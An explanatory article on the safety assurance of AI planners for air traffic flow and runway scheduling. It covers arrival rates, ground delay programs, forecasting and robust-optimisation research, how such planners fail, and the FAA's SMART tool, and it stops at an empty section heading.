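# Safety assurance of AI that plans air traffic flow and runway schedules in advance

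## How air traffic is planned and where AI enters

Air traffic management covers two jobs, tactical control and flow management. In tactical control, controllers keep aircraft safely apart, minute by minute, by telling pilots where to turn, how high to fly and how fast. Flow management happens mostly before departure, when staff match the number of flights to what airspace and runways can handle. AOPA's *Traffic Flow Management*, a guide from the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes the aim as avoiding too many aeroplanes in one place at once.

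Flow managers rely on planners, which are systems that forecast traffic and capacity and propose times, routes or an arrival order. In an AI planner, a model trained on data produces some of that output. What can go wrong with an AI planner, and who would notice, depends heavily on where it is used in the chain of decisions behind an ordinary flight. An imaginary evening flight from Chicago to LaGuardia, in New York, illustrates this chain.

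### The schedule

Planning starts with the airline, which publishes a departure time months ahead. At most US airports, it can do this without needing permission. At a few crowded airports, including LaGuardia, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits scheduled traffic by allocating slots, each of which allows one take-off or landing in a given period.

These caps limit the number of flights in a block of time, but not how they are spread within it. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Soper, 2026) gives figures for Reagan National airport in Washington. Soper led the air traffic control side of the official investigation into the January 2025 collision. The airport's cap was 67 slots an hour, 60 set by regulation and 7 by statute. But the FAA allocated the slots in 60-minute blocks, and some airlines bunched theirs into the first and last half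 hour of a two-hour stretch. At times the airport handled 80 or more take-offs and landings in an hour. The investigators wanted Reagan National to use 30-minute blocks, as LaGuardia does.

In Europe, the Network Manager, part of the intergovernmental organisation EUROCONTROL, provides flow management across 43 states. Its handbook for flow management staff, *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025), divides the work by lead time. Seven days or more ahead, staff look for large mismatches between traffic and capacity, such as those caused by air shows, sports events and military exercises. Over the six days before the day of operation, they compare expected traffic with predicted capacity in a system called PREDICT, test remedies there or in a simulator, and publish a daily plan. On the day itself, they adjust that plan in the live system, ETFMS. The manual calls this last phase "tactical flow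 management", which can be confusing because staff are still adjusting planned flights rather than separating aircraft.

The FAA has had fewer means of planning this far ahead, and it intends to fill that gap with a planning tool called SMART. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Modern Skies* (2026), SMART should help find delays "days, weeks, and even months in advance".

### How many landings a runway can take

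By the afternoon of the flight, the question has narrowed to how many aircraft LaGuardia can land that evening. The answer is the arrival rate: the number of landings an airport is expected to accept per hour in given conditions. The FAA's *Chapter 10. Terminal Operations, Services, and Equipment* starts from a simple division:

landings per hour = ground speed over the runway threshold (knots) ÷ spacing between arrivals (nautical miles)

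An extra 2.5 nautical miles between landing aircraft can halve an airport's capacity. Aircraft that cross the runway threshold at 130 knots, 2.5 miles apart, give 52 landings an hour. At 3 miles the rate falls to 43, and at 5 miles to 26.

Most of what determines the spacing between aircraft is outside a planner's control. Controllers must keep a minimum distance or time, called separation, between two aircraft. Part of this separation is needed because every aircraft trails a pair of vortices, called its wake, that can upset a lighter aircraft behind it. The required gap therefore depends on which type follows which. The landing order is worth optimising because the arrival rate is lower when many small jets follow large ones than when the same flights land in an order that needs smaller gaps.

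Strong headwinds also reduce the number of aircraft that can land each hour if controllers keep the distance between them fixed. *Stepping stones towards a safe AI in aviation*, a EUROCONTROL presentation (Llobet Lopez, 2021), gives an example in which a 5-mile gap takes 122 seconds to fly in light wind and 141 seconds in a strong headwind. Those times work out to about 29 and 25 landings an hour, respectively. Time-based separation, the subject of some of EUROCONTROL's work on AI, shortens the distance in a headwind so that the time between landings stays the same.

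Visibility also affects the rate, so under the FAA's method managers calculate a separate rate for each of four weather categories. In the best, controllers can steer pilots onto a visual approach. In the second, pilots cannot fly a full visual approach, but someone can still keep aircraft apart by eye on the final stretch. In the third, neither is possible. The worst category covers very low cloud or visibility, or conditions in which 2.5-mile spacing is unavailable. Managers repeat the calculation for each runway configuration, meaning the set of runways in use and the direction of traffic on them. They reduce the rate for intersecting runways, shared use by departures, a lack of fast exits and similar constraints, then add up the resulting rates for all the runways in use.

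An airport therefore has a table of arrival rates, which FAA managers review every February, and on the day somebody has to judge which entry applies. Aircraft mix, a wet runway, construction or broken equipment can justify a rate that isn't in the table, but the FAA's national Command Center must approve it. The rate is hard to plan around because it has to be forecast. A flight from Chicago to New York needs a departure time hours before anyone knows how low the cloud over New York will be when it arrives.

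### Waiting on the ground or in the air

Low cloud or poor visibility is the usual reason for a reduced arrival rate, according to the FAA's *Traffic Management Initiatives*, and when the shortfall seems likely to last, the Command Center can run a ground delay program. According to the FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*, the program gives each flight an arrival slot and subtracts the estimated time en route to set its departure time. If the Chicago flight gets a landing slot at 19:40 New York time and needs an hour and fifty minutes en route, it should take off at 17:50. An airspace flow program does the same for flights through a congested area of airspace. A ground stop keeps all flights that meet some criterion on the ground, usually with little or no warning, and overrides every other measure.

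The European equivalent is more automatic. When traffic is likely to exceed capacity somewhere, staff first look for extra capacity, for instance by splitting a sector between more controllers, or for a route around the problem. If that fails, they impose a "regulation", a limit on the number of flights per hour past a given point. The local flow management position, the desk responsible for this work at each control centre, makes the final decision on a regulation in its own area, and the Network Manager decides on measures that affect several areas. A program called CASA (Computer Assisted Slot Allocation) then allocates the take-off slots. In Pierre's example of a four-hour regulation at 28 flights an hour, CASA builds a list of 112 slots about two minutes apart. It provisionally assigns flights to slots by their estimated time at the restricted point, rearranges them as new flight plans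 arrive, and sends each flight a take-off time two hours before it is due to leave its stand. In European Union law this calculated take-off time is also called a "departure slot", which is unrelated to the right to appear in an airline schedule.

A flight that must wait to land can take the same delay at its departure gate or in the air near its destination. Suppose an airport expects 40 arrivals an hour, and fog cuts the landing rate to 30 an hour for three hours. By the end, 30 flights are waiting, and at that rate the last will land an hour later. Flights held at their gates burn almost no fuel and need no attention from controllers. But if the fog lifts early, flights still at gates in Chicago are two hours from the runway, and landing slots go unused. Aircraft circling nearby could use those slots immediately, but they burn fuel, fill holding patterns that controllers must manage, and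 can wait only as long as their fuel lasts.

The FAA says it prefers to limit airborne holding, but planning still depends on the forecast. Runway time is wasted if the forecast is too pessimistic, and if it is too optimistic, more aircraft take off than the runway can accept and some have to be delayed in the air.

### The last hour

Once the Chicago flight is airborne, its place in the landing queue still has to be settled. An arrival manager is software that proposes a landing order and times for approaching flights, and the main American one is Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM). The FAA's *Section 25. Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM)* explains that the tool uses the flight plan and wind forecasts to estimate when each aircraft will reach a fixed point on its route, then schedules crossing times that keep the desired interval between aircraft. In an FAA example, three Newark flights would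 all reach the same airspace boundary at 11:00. TBFM leaves one at 11:00 and moves the others to 11:05 and 11:10, and controllers delay those two by assigning a slower speed or a different altitude.

Aircraft need smaller corrections when arrival sequencing begins further from the airport. AINonline's *FAA Deploys New Time Based Air Traffic Metering System* (2013) reports that the FAA had installed Time Based Flow Management (TBFM) in all 20 of its en route centres, with metering points as much as 400 nautical miles from the edge of the airport's terminal airspace. In Europe, SESAR JU, the EU's partnership for air traffic research, describes arrival managers that plan the sequence an hour or more before touchdown and up to 200 miles away. Heathrow, Munich and Copenhagen are among the airports that have one. The European ATM Master Plan's *ATC15.2 Arrival Management Extended to En-route Airspace*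 (2022) calls for at least 180 miles at the busiest airports, unless geography means the extra distance would bring no benefit.

People still make several decisions with TBFM. The facility that manages it chooses its settings and hours of use, and the Command Center resolves disputes between facilities. TBFM can suggest to controllers a speed that would meet the schedule, but the controller gives the instruction. The facility must also watch the total airborne delay and act when it exceeds, or looks likely to exceed, what the sectors can absorb. Staff also use TBFM to set release times for departures to a metered airport, so a short flight may wait on the runway in Boston for a gap in the stream from Chicago.

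TBFM coverage is uneven. Soper reports that the FAA had installed it at Reagan National but not activated it, although the airport has the busiest single runway in the country.

### Separation and collision avoidance

This planning produces only a set of intended times. Tactical control begins when two aircraft come near each other, and the controller must keep them separated even if they are off schedule. Decisions at this stage take effect within minutes or seconds. Radar displays, spacing markers and alarms help controllers, who may also let pilots keep clear of each other by sight in good weather.

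The Washington accident shows how little time there can be to prevent a collision. The conflict alert, an alarm for the controller, first went off 26 seconds before the Army helicopter and the airliner collided, when they were 1.6 miles apart on converging courses. Investigators believed the controller should then have issued a safety alert to the crews, but the controller did not.

An airborne collision avoidance system adds another layer in the cockpit. The European Union (2020) defines it as a system that uses transponder signals, works independently of ground equipment, and advises the pilot about conflicting aircraft. Because it is independent, it can still help when the plan and the controller have both failed. It gives no advice about aircraft without a suitable transponder.

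### What software has long done

Very little of the planning described so far needs machine learning. A paper on TBFM's predecessor, *Traffic Management Advisor (TMA)*, describes a system that already predicted arrival times continuously and fed them to scheduling algorithms. The European ATM Master Plan set 2007 as the starting date for introducing basic arrival managers across Europe, and cites a functional specification from 1999. CASA allocates slots by a priority rule that people wrote. Such software can still produce a bad plan, but an engineer can, at least in principle, trace through the rules why a flight got 11:05.

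Machine learning seems to enter air traffic planning mainly through forecasts. Llobet Lopez listed five uses that EUROCONTROL was proposing in March 2021: forecasting traffic in the days before operation, predicting how aircraft climb and descend, detecting congestion in the network, resolving it, and time-based separation. Most of these supply a better estimate to an existing process, but software that resolves congestion would also choose the remedy. The list is more than five years old and is not a survey of what is in service today.

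Time-based separation is the best documented of the five. The tool takes in aircraft positions, types and weather, selects a pair of aircraft, and displays a marker on the controller's screen showing how far back the follower should be. Llobet Lopez's diagram labels three components as machine-learned. They appear to be the model of how the aircraft will fly the approach and two models that add a buffer for uncertainty. Ordinary code selects the pair and combines the results, so the marker depends on a learned prediction even though the surrounding logic is not learned. An AI planner can have the same structure, with an inspectable scheduler that uses input from a learned model. The Department of Transportation has announced traffic flow and conflict predictions for SMART but has not said which of them, if any, come from a trained model.

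### Time horizon and authority

People often call planning advice low-risk because it is given early and because a person makes the decision. A system can have one of these properties without the other.

Time horizon is the time between a system's output and the moment it affects an aircraft. Authority is how far the output takes effect without a person's decision, on a scale that runs from information through advice to automatic action. Existing tools already occupy all four corners:

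| | Lower authority | Higher authority |
|---|---|---|
| Longer horizon | PREDICT compares traffic with capacity up to six days ahead; staff decide what to do about it. | CASA picks a take-off time and sends it two hours before the flight leaves its stand. |
| Shorter horizon | A conflict alert sounds seconds before a possible collision; the controller has to respond. | The time-based separation tool decides the gap between two aircraft on final approach; the controller steers to it. |

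People tend to overlook CASA, which sets the time for each flight under a regulation. Staff decide that the regulation is necessary, set its rate, and can intervene by hand. If an AI planner supplied the traffic forecast behind such a regulation, its errors could affect hundreds of aircraft through a process that Pierre calls "largely automatic".

EUROCONTROL rates automation separately for acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Llobet Lopez rates the separation tool as fully automated for the first two and gives it a low level of automatic decision making for the third, while the controller still carries out the action. Saying that a human is in control is therefore true but incomplete, because the tool works out the gap between aircraft. A system that sent turn instructions straight to the cockpit would have much more authority.

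Time horizon can also be hard to define, because it can vary between outputs of the same product. After CASA sends a flight its take-off time, it searches every minute for a better one until a cut-off shortly before departure. TBFM may schedule one aircraft while it is still hundreds of miles away and another as it waits for release at a nearby airport. A planner that works months ahead can likewise become a short-horizon tool if its owner lets it revise plans on the day.

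### The safety case and the fallback

Aviation's usual way of setting out why a system may go into service is a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A minimal one for an AI planner that proposes departure times to LaGuardia might run like this (the example is invented):

- Claim: using the planner's proposed departure times, with Command Center staff approving each program, does not make a loss of separation near LaGuardia more likely.
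- Argument: the planner changes only when aircraft leave, controllers still separate them, and the number arriving in any hour stays within what those controllers can handle.
- Evidence: in six months of shadow operation, with the planner running on live data while nobody acted on its output, its plans would have exceeded the actual arrival rate no more often than the existing ones did.
- Assumption: airlines and controllers will behave much as they did during those six months once the planner's times are real.

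Each line can fail separately. The evidence might be sound but the assumption false, if airlines start filing flights differently to get better times. All four might hold for LaGuardia in a mild winter but provide little evidence about safety in a summer of thunderstorms. The words "stated use" and "stated setting" are important because they limit what the safety case covers. A case for advice that staff approve does not cover the same software once it issues times by itself.

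A safety case normally also has to cover the fallback, the procedure for when a system fails or someone rejects its output. The FAA requires a facility that cannot use TBFM to tell the Command Center, justify the decision and log it. The FAA prefers TBFM to miles-in-trail, the older method of asking for a fixed distance between successive aircraft in a stream, so most facilities would presumably go back to miles-in-trail. That method is simple and needs no arrival forecast, but it can fall short even in ordinary use. At Reagan National, where TBFM was switched off and miles-in-trail was used daily, Soper reports that the tower regularly received less spacing than it had asked for, which added to its controllers' workload. A safety case that relies on this fallback would need evidence of how well it works when the planner becomes unavailable on a busy evening with aircraft already on their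 way.

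## How an AI planner forecasts and schedules, and how it goes wrong

To set departure times for flights into LaGuardia one evening, a planner must forecast how many flights will arrive in each period and how many the runways will be able to accept. It then assigns each flight a departure time that keeps arrivals within capacity, shows the schedule to a flow manager, and recalculates as flights take off and the weather changes. Errors can occur at any step, but the forecasts, which use most of the machine learning, are the most uncertain.

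### Forecasting demand

A planner can't forecast demand just by counting the flight plans airlines file, because flights leave late and controllers turn or slow them on the way. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* that an aircraft can miss its latest planned entry into a sector even within a 15-minute horizon. They trained a model to forecast how many aircraft would appear in the next 15 minutes in two regions around an international airport, the low approach airspace and the busier airspace above it. Its input is a snapshot of the aircraft in surveillance range, including their positions, velocities and some signs of where controllers are sending them.

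They tested the model on the last tenth of eight months of data from 2025. The average error was 1.3 aircraft in the lower region and 1.4 in the upper one. Assuming that the next 15 minutes would look like the last gave errors of 2.4 and 4.2. A version that classified each aircraft separately and added up the results had an average error of 3.2 in both regions. The joint forecast may have done better because aircraft affect one another, for instance when a controller slows one to make room for another. These results do not show how well a model can forecast demand several hours ahead, as a ground delay program requires. Many of the flights in such a program will not have taken off when staff design it.

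### Forecasting capacity

Capacity is harder to learn from past data, partly because nobody observes it directly. If 20 aircraft land in an hour, the runway may have been full, or only 20 aircraft may have come. *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the 15-minute periods in which an airport looked saturated. A period counted as saturated for arrivals if the number of landings was in the airport's top tenth, if it was no more than 80% of scheduled demand, or if at least two flights were late and the average delay was 15 minutes or more. About a quarter of the periods met at least one of these criteria. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose some of the thresholds by judgement and didn't test how much the results depend on them.

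They then trained a small neural network for arrivals and another for departures at each of 30 major US airports, using data from 2019. Each network takes the weather and the runways in use as inputs, and outputs a probability for every possible rate in each quarter-hour of the next 12 hours, such as a 70% chance of nine landings and a 10% chance of eight. These probabilities are more useful than a single number because staff have to commit to a rate early. Buxi (2012), in *Generating day-of-operation probabilistic capacity scenarios from weather forecasts*, notes that staff must usually choose a ground delay program's arrival rate more than two hours ahead, using weather forecasts that are seldom accurate.

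### Assigning times

With both forecasts in hand, scheduling becomes an optimisation problem. For each flight i, let eᵢ be the time it would land without delay, gᵢ its delay on the ground and aᵢ its delay in the air, so that it lands at tᵢ = eᵢ + gᵢ + aᵢ. Let G and A be the costs of a minute of each kind of delay. A simple version is then:

- Minimise the sum over all flights of G × gᵢ + A × aᵢ.
- In every period, the number of landings must not exceed the arrival rate for that period.
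- If flight i lands directly before flight j, then tⱼ − tᵢ must be at least sᵢⱼ, the minimum spacing for those two aircraft types.
- No delay can be negative.

Research models add more detail. *A New Simheuristic Approach for Stochastic Runway Scheduling* (2022) gives each flight its own relative cost of delay. Wu and colleagues schedule all 30 airports together and require at least 45 minutes between an aircraft's landing and its next departure, so a late arrival in Chicago can delay a flight to New York.

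If the arrival rate were certain, the best plan would put all of the delay on the ground, because ground delay is cheaper than airborne delay. Airborne delay occurs when the forecast is wrong or a flight does not keep to its time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Ground Delay Program Revision* (2024) gives an example from Newark in 2019. The plan contained 159 hours of delay, all of which could be taken on the ground. On the day, flights accumulated 243 hours of ground delay and 293 hours of arrival delay. The 50-hour difference presumably built up after departure.

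A short program can check an optimiser's schedule against its constraints by counting the landings in each period and measuring the gap between each consecutive pair. But the arrival rate used in those constraints is a forecast, which nobody can check until the period is over. A schedule can therefore satisfy every constraint and still send more aircraft than the airport can land.

Some systems use machine learning for decisions as well as forecasts. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (2022) describes a tool that recommends which runways to use. Its developers trained it on past records by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's choices according to a score for their results. The survey also describes models that learn to reproduce experts' hourly decisions about ground delay programs. Such a model outputs a decision, so there may be no list of constraints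 to check it against.

### Presenting and updating the plan

The planner might show a flow manager a proposed rate of 28 landings an hour from 18:00 to 21:00, with a list of new departure times. *Excess Delay from GDP* (2024) reports that specialists currently rely heavily on experience and intuition to choose measures, with guidance from software. It therefore matters that the proposed rate alone doesn't show whether the forecast gave fog a 30% or a 90% chance.

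Closer to the runway, updates come every few minutes. *A Data-Driven Model Predictive Control Framework for Multi-Aircraft TMA Routing* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheduler for arrivals within 50 nautical miles of Singapore's Changi airport. The learned model forecasts only when each aircraft will reach the 50-mile boundary, because controllers hold and turn aircraft so often inside it that landing times are hard to predict. An optimiser then chooses routes, speeds and holding times, keeping aircraft at least 60 seconds apart. On one day's data the boundary forecast had an error of about 170 seconds, nearly three times the minimum gap, so two aircraft could easily arrive in the opposite order from the one forecast.

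Frequent recalculation helps with this, but only if the optimiser finishes in time. It took about 2 seconds to schedule 10 aircraft arriving within 10 minutes, and about 43 minutes to schedule 27, which is much denser traffic than Changi normally sees. Zhang and colleagues then had it plan 10 minutes ahead, apply the first 5 minutes of the plan, and then plan again. This cut the total computing time for a busy real hour with 36 arrivals from 785 seconds to 103, without increasing the average landing time. But in simulations with random disturbances to travel times, the optimiser found no plan that satisfied all the constraints in some runs, and this happened more often as the disturbances grew.

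### A runway that takes 36 landings, or 28

An invented example shows why the forecast matters. Suppose 36 evenly spaced flights are due to land in one hour. The runway can handle 36 landings an hour in clear weather and 28 in fog. The chance of fog is 30%, and staff must set the departure times before anyone knows whether there will be fog.

If they plan for 36 and the fog comes, one aircraft lands every 2 minutes 9 seconds while another arrives every 1 minute 40 seconds. At the end of the hour, 28 have landed and 8 are still waiting. The last lands about 17 minutes late, and the 36 flights wait in the air for about 317 minutes in total.

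In the single-airport model in *Distributionally Robust Airport Ground Holding Problem under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2023), the queue at the end of each period is the queue at the start plus arrivals minus landings, here 0 + 36 − 28 = 8. If the fog lasts and another 36 flights arrive in the next hour, the queue grows to 16 and the last flight waits 34 minutes.

If staff plan for 28 landings, the same 317 minutes of delay occur at departure gates whether or not the fog comes. If there is no fog, 8 landing slots go unused during the hour.

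San Francisco has long had a version of this problem. Clark (2009), in *Investigating a New Ground Delay Program Strategy for Coping with SFO Stratus*, explains that low summer cloud stops aircraft from approaching the airport's close parallel runways side by side and roughly halves the arrival rate. Clark reports that 3 to 20 landing slots typically go unused after the cloud clears, while the held flights are still on their way.

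A forecast's average error doesn't distinguish between these two mistakes. For example, over seven clear evenings and three foggy ones, one forecasting tool might always predict 36 landings an hour, which is 8 too many on each foggy evening. Another might correctly predict 28 on the foggy evenings but also predict 28 on three of the clear ones, which is 8 too few. Both tools have an average error of 2.4 landings an hour. Staff who followed the first would have 8 aircraft waiting in the air at the end of the hour on each foggy evening. With the second, they would have none waiting but would waste a total of 24 landing places on the three clear evenings.

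The choice between the two plans depends on how much more airborne delay costs than ground delay. Wu and colleagues cite a range of 1.2 to 3 times as much. At 3 times, the expected cost of planning for 36 is equivalent to about 285 minutes of ground delay (0.3 × 317 × 3), compared with 317 minutes for planning for 28. A planner that minimised expected delay cost would therefore choose 36 and accept a queue on three evenings in ten. An intermediate rate, such as 32, would do no better. The choice changes only when the chance of fog rises above one in three.

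### Planning for a forecast that may be wrong

That calculation assumes the 30% is correct. Wu and colleagues use distributionally robust optimisation, which allows for errors in the probabilities themselves. The optimiser considers every probability forecast within a set distance of the original and picks the plan with the lowest expected cost under the worst of them.

They measure distance with the Wasserstein metric, which is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. In the runway example, raising the chance of fog from 30% to 40% moves 0.1 of the probability by 8 landings, a distance of 0.8. If 0.8 is the maximum distance allowed, called the radius, the worst case is a 40% chance of fog. Planning for 36 landings then has an expected cost of 0.4 × 317 × 3, or about 381, so the planner chooses 28. A radius of zero would give the original plan, and a very large radius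 would make the planner plan for fog every evening.

Wu and colleagues compared three kinds of plan on six days in 2019. The deterministic plan assumed that each airport would operate at its highest predicted capacity. The stochastic plan used the forecast probabilities unchanged, and the robust plan allowed for errors in them. The researchers set the cost of airborne delay at three times that of ground delay, then calculated each plan's total cost when capacity was 10% to 50% below the forecast.

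| Capacity shortfall | Saving of robust plan over stochastic plan | Saving of robust plan over deterministic plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.1% to 0.8% | 40.0% to 45.4% |
| 20% | 3.4% to 5.7% | 40.9% to 46.0% |
| 30% | 7.3% to 10.9% | 43.4% to 46.1% |
| 40% | 9.0% to 14.2% | 42.8% to 45.0% |
| 50% | 10.0% to 15.6% | 39.7% to 44.0% |

The large savings in the last column mostly reflect a weak baseline, since few flow managers would plan for the best case at every airport. The comparison with the stochastic plan is more informative, but the test favours the robust method. The model had badly overestimated capacity on all six days, the shortfalls were synthetic, and the savings are for the radius that worked best in each row, which an operator would have to guess beforehand. If the forecast is right, a larger radius makes the plan more expensive.

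The study probably also understates the cost of a long shortfall, because its published equations count the cost of delay from excess flights in each quarter-hour but don't add those flights to the next one. The study makes a reasonable case for robust planning when forecasts are far too optimistic, but it doesn't show how often forecasts are that optimistic, and it measures cost rather than safety.

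### Checks before anyone uses the plan

A better optimiser still needs some test of its output before release. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, reviewed learned scheduling in other fields, largely manufacturing and computing. They propose three checks, which would apply to the LaGuardia planner roughly as follows:

- Feasibility: does the finished schedule satisfy the stated constraints? For LaGuardia, these would include the arrival rate, the spacing and the time each aircraft needs between flights.
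- Performance: what evidence supports the claimed quality or risk of the schedule? "Lowest expected delay if fog has a 30% chance" is a claim of this kind.
- Applicability: does that evidence cover tonight's conditions? A planner tested with two runways open may have no relevant evidence for an evening with one.

The plan for 36 landings would pass a feasibility check even on a foggy evening, because the check would use the forecast rate. It would also pass a performance check if the 30% was a fair estimate. Only the applicability check tests whether the fog forecast is reliable in tonight's weather. Across the studies they classified, Liu and colleagues found less direct evidence on this kind of check, which detects the limits of a system's validity, and on retesting after changes than on feasibility or performance. Their representative examples of feasibility controls also included no direct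 evidence of an independently built program checking the finished schedule.

When a planner combines a learned model with a conventional optimiser, the optimiser's guarantees cover only the choices that the model leaves open. If the model fixes the landing order and the optimiser then sets the times, the result may be the best schedule for that order, but a different order, with fewer small jets behind large ones, could have allowed more aircraft to land.

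Liu and colleagues separately consider recovery, meaning what happens when a schedule fails a check or misses its deadline. A recovery plan has to produce an acceptable alternative while there is still time to use it. If a flight should leave at 17:50, a replacement time issued at 18:00 is too late. The evidence on this is limited. One study in the review included a backup method that its tests never triggered. Another described planners changing schedules by hand but did not report how often they did so or whether they finished in time.

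### Ways the calculation fails

The simplest failure is stale or wrong input. According to *Excess Delay from GDP*, actual arrivals differ from the plan partly because of cancellations and "pop-ups", which are flights that appear after staff have drawn up the program. Surveillance data can also go missing. Wang and colleagues filled gaps by repeating each aircraft's last known state. This was harmless in their data, where only 0.04% of observations were missing and no gap exceeded 12 seconds. An aircraft at 300 knots flies one nautical mile in that time. If a live feed stopped for 10 minutes and the software did the same, that aircraft could be 50 nautical miles from its recorded position.

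A model may also be used in conditions absent from its training data. Wang and colleagues' data cover only March to October, so if that airport has snow or winter fog, the model's error in those conditions could be much larger than 1.3 aircraft. Construction can have the same effect at any time of year, because a closed runway exit changes how quickly aircraft clear the runway. Learning assurance means gathering evidence that a model's data, training and testing suit its intended use, partly to find such gaps in advance.

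Unfamiliar conditions are more dangerous to a plan when the model is overconfident. Wu and colleagues' networks gave a range for each forecast that should have contained the actual capacity 90% of the time. For arrivals at LaGuardia, the range contained it 58% of the time, and the rate at most of the other airports was between 45% and 75%. The paper calls this "underconfidence", but ranges that are too narrow indicate overconfidence. A flow manager relying on LaGuardia's ranges would expect the actual capacity to fall outside them one time in ten, but it would do so about four times in ten. A robust planner can compensate if someone has set its radius wide enough.

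Even with good forecasts, the planner may have the wrong objective. In the runway example, the plan called for 36 landings because the formula counted only minutes of delay, not the number of aircraft waiting at once or the controllers' workload. Forty minutes of waiting counts the same whether one aircraft waits the whole time or eight wait five minutes each, although controllers would probably find these situations very different. Training a model to imitate experts doesn't avoid the problem, because the model can copy their habits, including any excess caution, along with their skill.

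A planner's advice can change the traffic it is meant to forecast. Suppose a planner predicts that LaGuardia can take only 28 landings an hour, and staff limit arrivals to 28 on an evening when 36 could have landed. Landings then come to 78% of scheduled demand. Under Wu and colleagues' rule for finding saturated periods, that evening could enter the training data with a capacity of 28, and the next model would learn the cautious plan as a physical limit. Retraining can also distort demand forecasts. If delays prevent a predicted rush at 18:00, a model retrained on the result may underestimate demand at that hour.

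Frequent updating also causes problems when small changes in a forecast produce large changes in the plan. In the runway example, the best planned rate drops from 36 to 28 when the chance of fog passes one in three. If the forecast moved from 32% to 34% and back, the rate would change twice, along with many departure times, and crews and airport staff would have to follow each change. *Balancing adaptability and predictability* (2026) presents an optimisation method that limits the number of revisions. When applied to ground holding, the method counts a revision whenever any flight's planned take-off time changes. However, a planner that has used up its revisions can't respond if the fog does arrive.

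Finally, a wrong arrival rate affects every flight in the program, whereas a controller's mistake may affect two. The same error can also occur at several airports at once. Wu and colleagues treat each airport's capacity as independent, though they acknowledge that regional weather can reduce it at several together. Suppose LaGuardia, Kennedy and Newark each had the runway in the example, with a 30% chance of fog. If the three chances were independent, all three airports would have fog on about one evening in 37. If fog always covered the whole area, they would all have it on three evenings in ten. On those evenings, plans for 36 landings at each airport would leave a total of 24 aircraft waiting over the New York area at the end of the hour.

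## The case for trying planning advice in live use under human review

The FAA put SMART into live use without first publishing evidence that its forecasts are accurate. Officials defend this by pointing to what happens after a forecast goes wrong: people can reject the advice, and controllers keep aircraft apart whatever the plan was. The Department of Transportation makes the same case, and the main US airline association and Delta Air Lines support the tool. They have argued it in pieces, through press releases, interviews and testimony to Congress. In its strongest form the argument has five steps, each of which depends on a premise:

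1. *An error in SMART cannot move an aircraft by itself.* The premise is that SMART only advises planners and sends no instructions to pilots.
2. *A fault in SMART cannot disable the tools that controllers use.* This requires the software to run separately from the systems in towers and en route centres.
3. *Most bad advice goes no further than somebody's desk.* Here the premise is that several people review each recommendation and are free to refuse it.
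4. *Bad advice that gets past them causes delay, not a collision.* That follows if controllers still separate aircraft, and can do so in whatever traffic the plan produces.
5. *Waiting has a cost of its own.* If better planning reduces congestion, and congestion adds to controllers' workload, then a delayed launch prolongs a strain that the tool could have eased.

The case depends most on the premise that controllers can safely handle any traffic a plan sends them. If that is true, even a bad recommendation that everybody approves leads only to holding and diversions. Otherwise, the right to refuse advice makes a dangerous plan less likely to take effect but doesn't rule it out.

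Only the claim about what is lost by waiting depends on SMART's forecasts being good. The rest of the argument would hold even if the planner were wrong half the time, which helps explain why supporters are comfortable measuring its accuracy in live use. They can add that shadow operation would show which routes SMART recommends, but only live use would show whether a facility would accept them or an airline would fly them.

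### What the FAA bought

According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford personally led the SMART project, and Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence competed for the work. Air Space Intelligence won the 12-year contract, which is worth about $875 million and which the FAA announced on 22 June 2026. WBOI's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) describes the winner as a relatively small company that had already made AI-enhanced software for dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights, at Alaska Airlines and other carriers.

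That record with airlines is some evidence that the technology works, and the company's chief executive calls it "commercially proven". But a dispatcher looks for good routes for one airline's flights. The FAA has to balance everyone's flights, and a gap in the weather may have room for one of them but not for thirty.

The contract covers two products, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) and SMART. FMDS will replace the FAA's old traffic flow system at the Command Center. It will estimate traffic and capacity from flight plans, airline schedules and live aircraft positions, and managers will use it to adjust flight times and routes. SMART, which the US Department of Transportation calls "an enhancement within FMDS", will use the same data to coordinate schedules and routes before aircraft depart.

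SMART launched before FMDS, the system it is meant to enhance. On 1 December, the trade publication MeriTalk reports, Bedford told a House subcommittee that the FAA had identified SMART as something it could test with airlines while FMDS was still in development. For now SMART runs in the cloud as a "planning layer" beside the existing systems, according to the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a fact sheet that predates the launch. This helps the case for a trial, because staff who distrust SMART can go back to their earlier tools. Going back will be harder once FMDS has replaced some of those tools.

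SMART draws on about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. Staffing matters because a centre short of controllers can handle fewer aircraft, even in perfect weather.

Officials have claimed several time horizons for SMART. Flying Magazine's *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future* (2026) quotes a Thales director as saying that the FAA wanted forecasts from six months to a few hours ahead. In June the Department of Transportation promised a range of days to months. By the September launch, the FAA was saying "hours, days and even weeks ahead", according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. The FAA also says that SMART updates its recommendations throughout the day as conditions change, so at least part of the product works at short notice.

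The public knows much less about the models. The fact sheet and the June announcement don't specify the type of model, the training data or the error rate. It is also unclear what kind of "conflicts" SMART is meant to predict. To a controller, a conflict means two aircraft on course to come too close. But Bedford has spoken of "scheduling conflicts" that lead to delays, which suggests that SMART mostly looks for times when too many flights would need the same airspace or runway.

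Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI", according to Reuters reporter Shepardson, to make the point that controllers, not the software, remain in charge. His remark describes the tool's authority but not how often its forecasts are wrong, and a tool can give poor advice even if it has no authority.

### From the SMART centre to a flight

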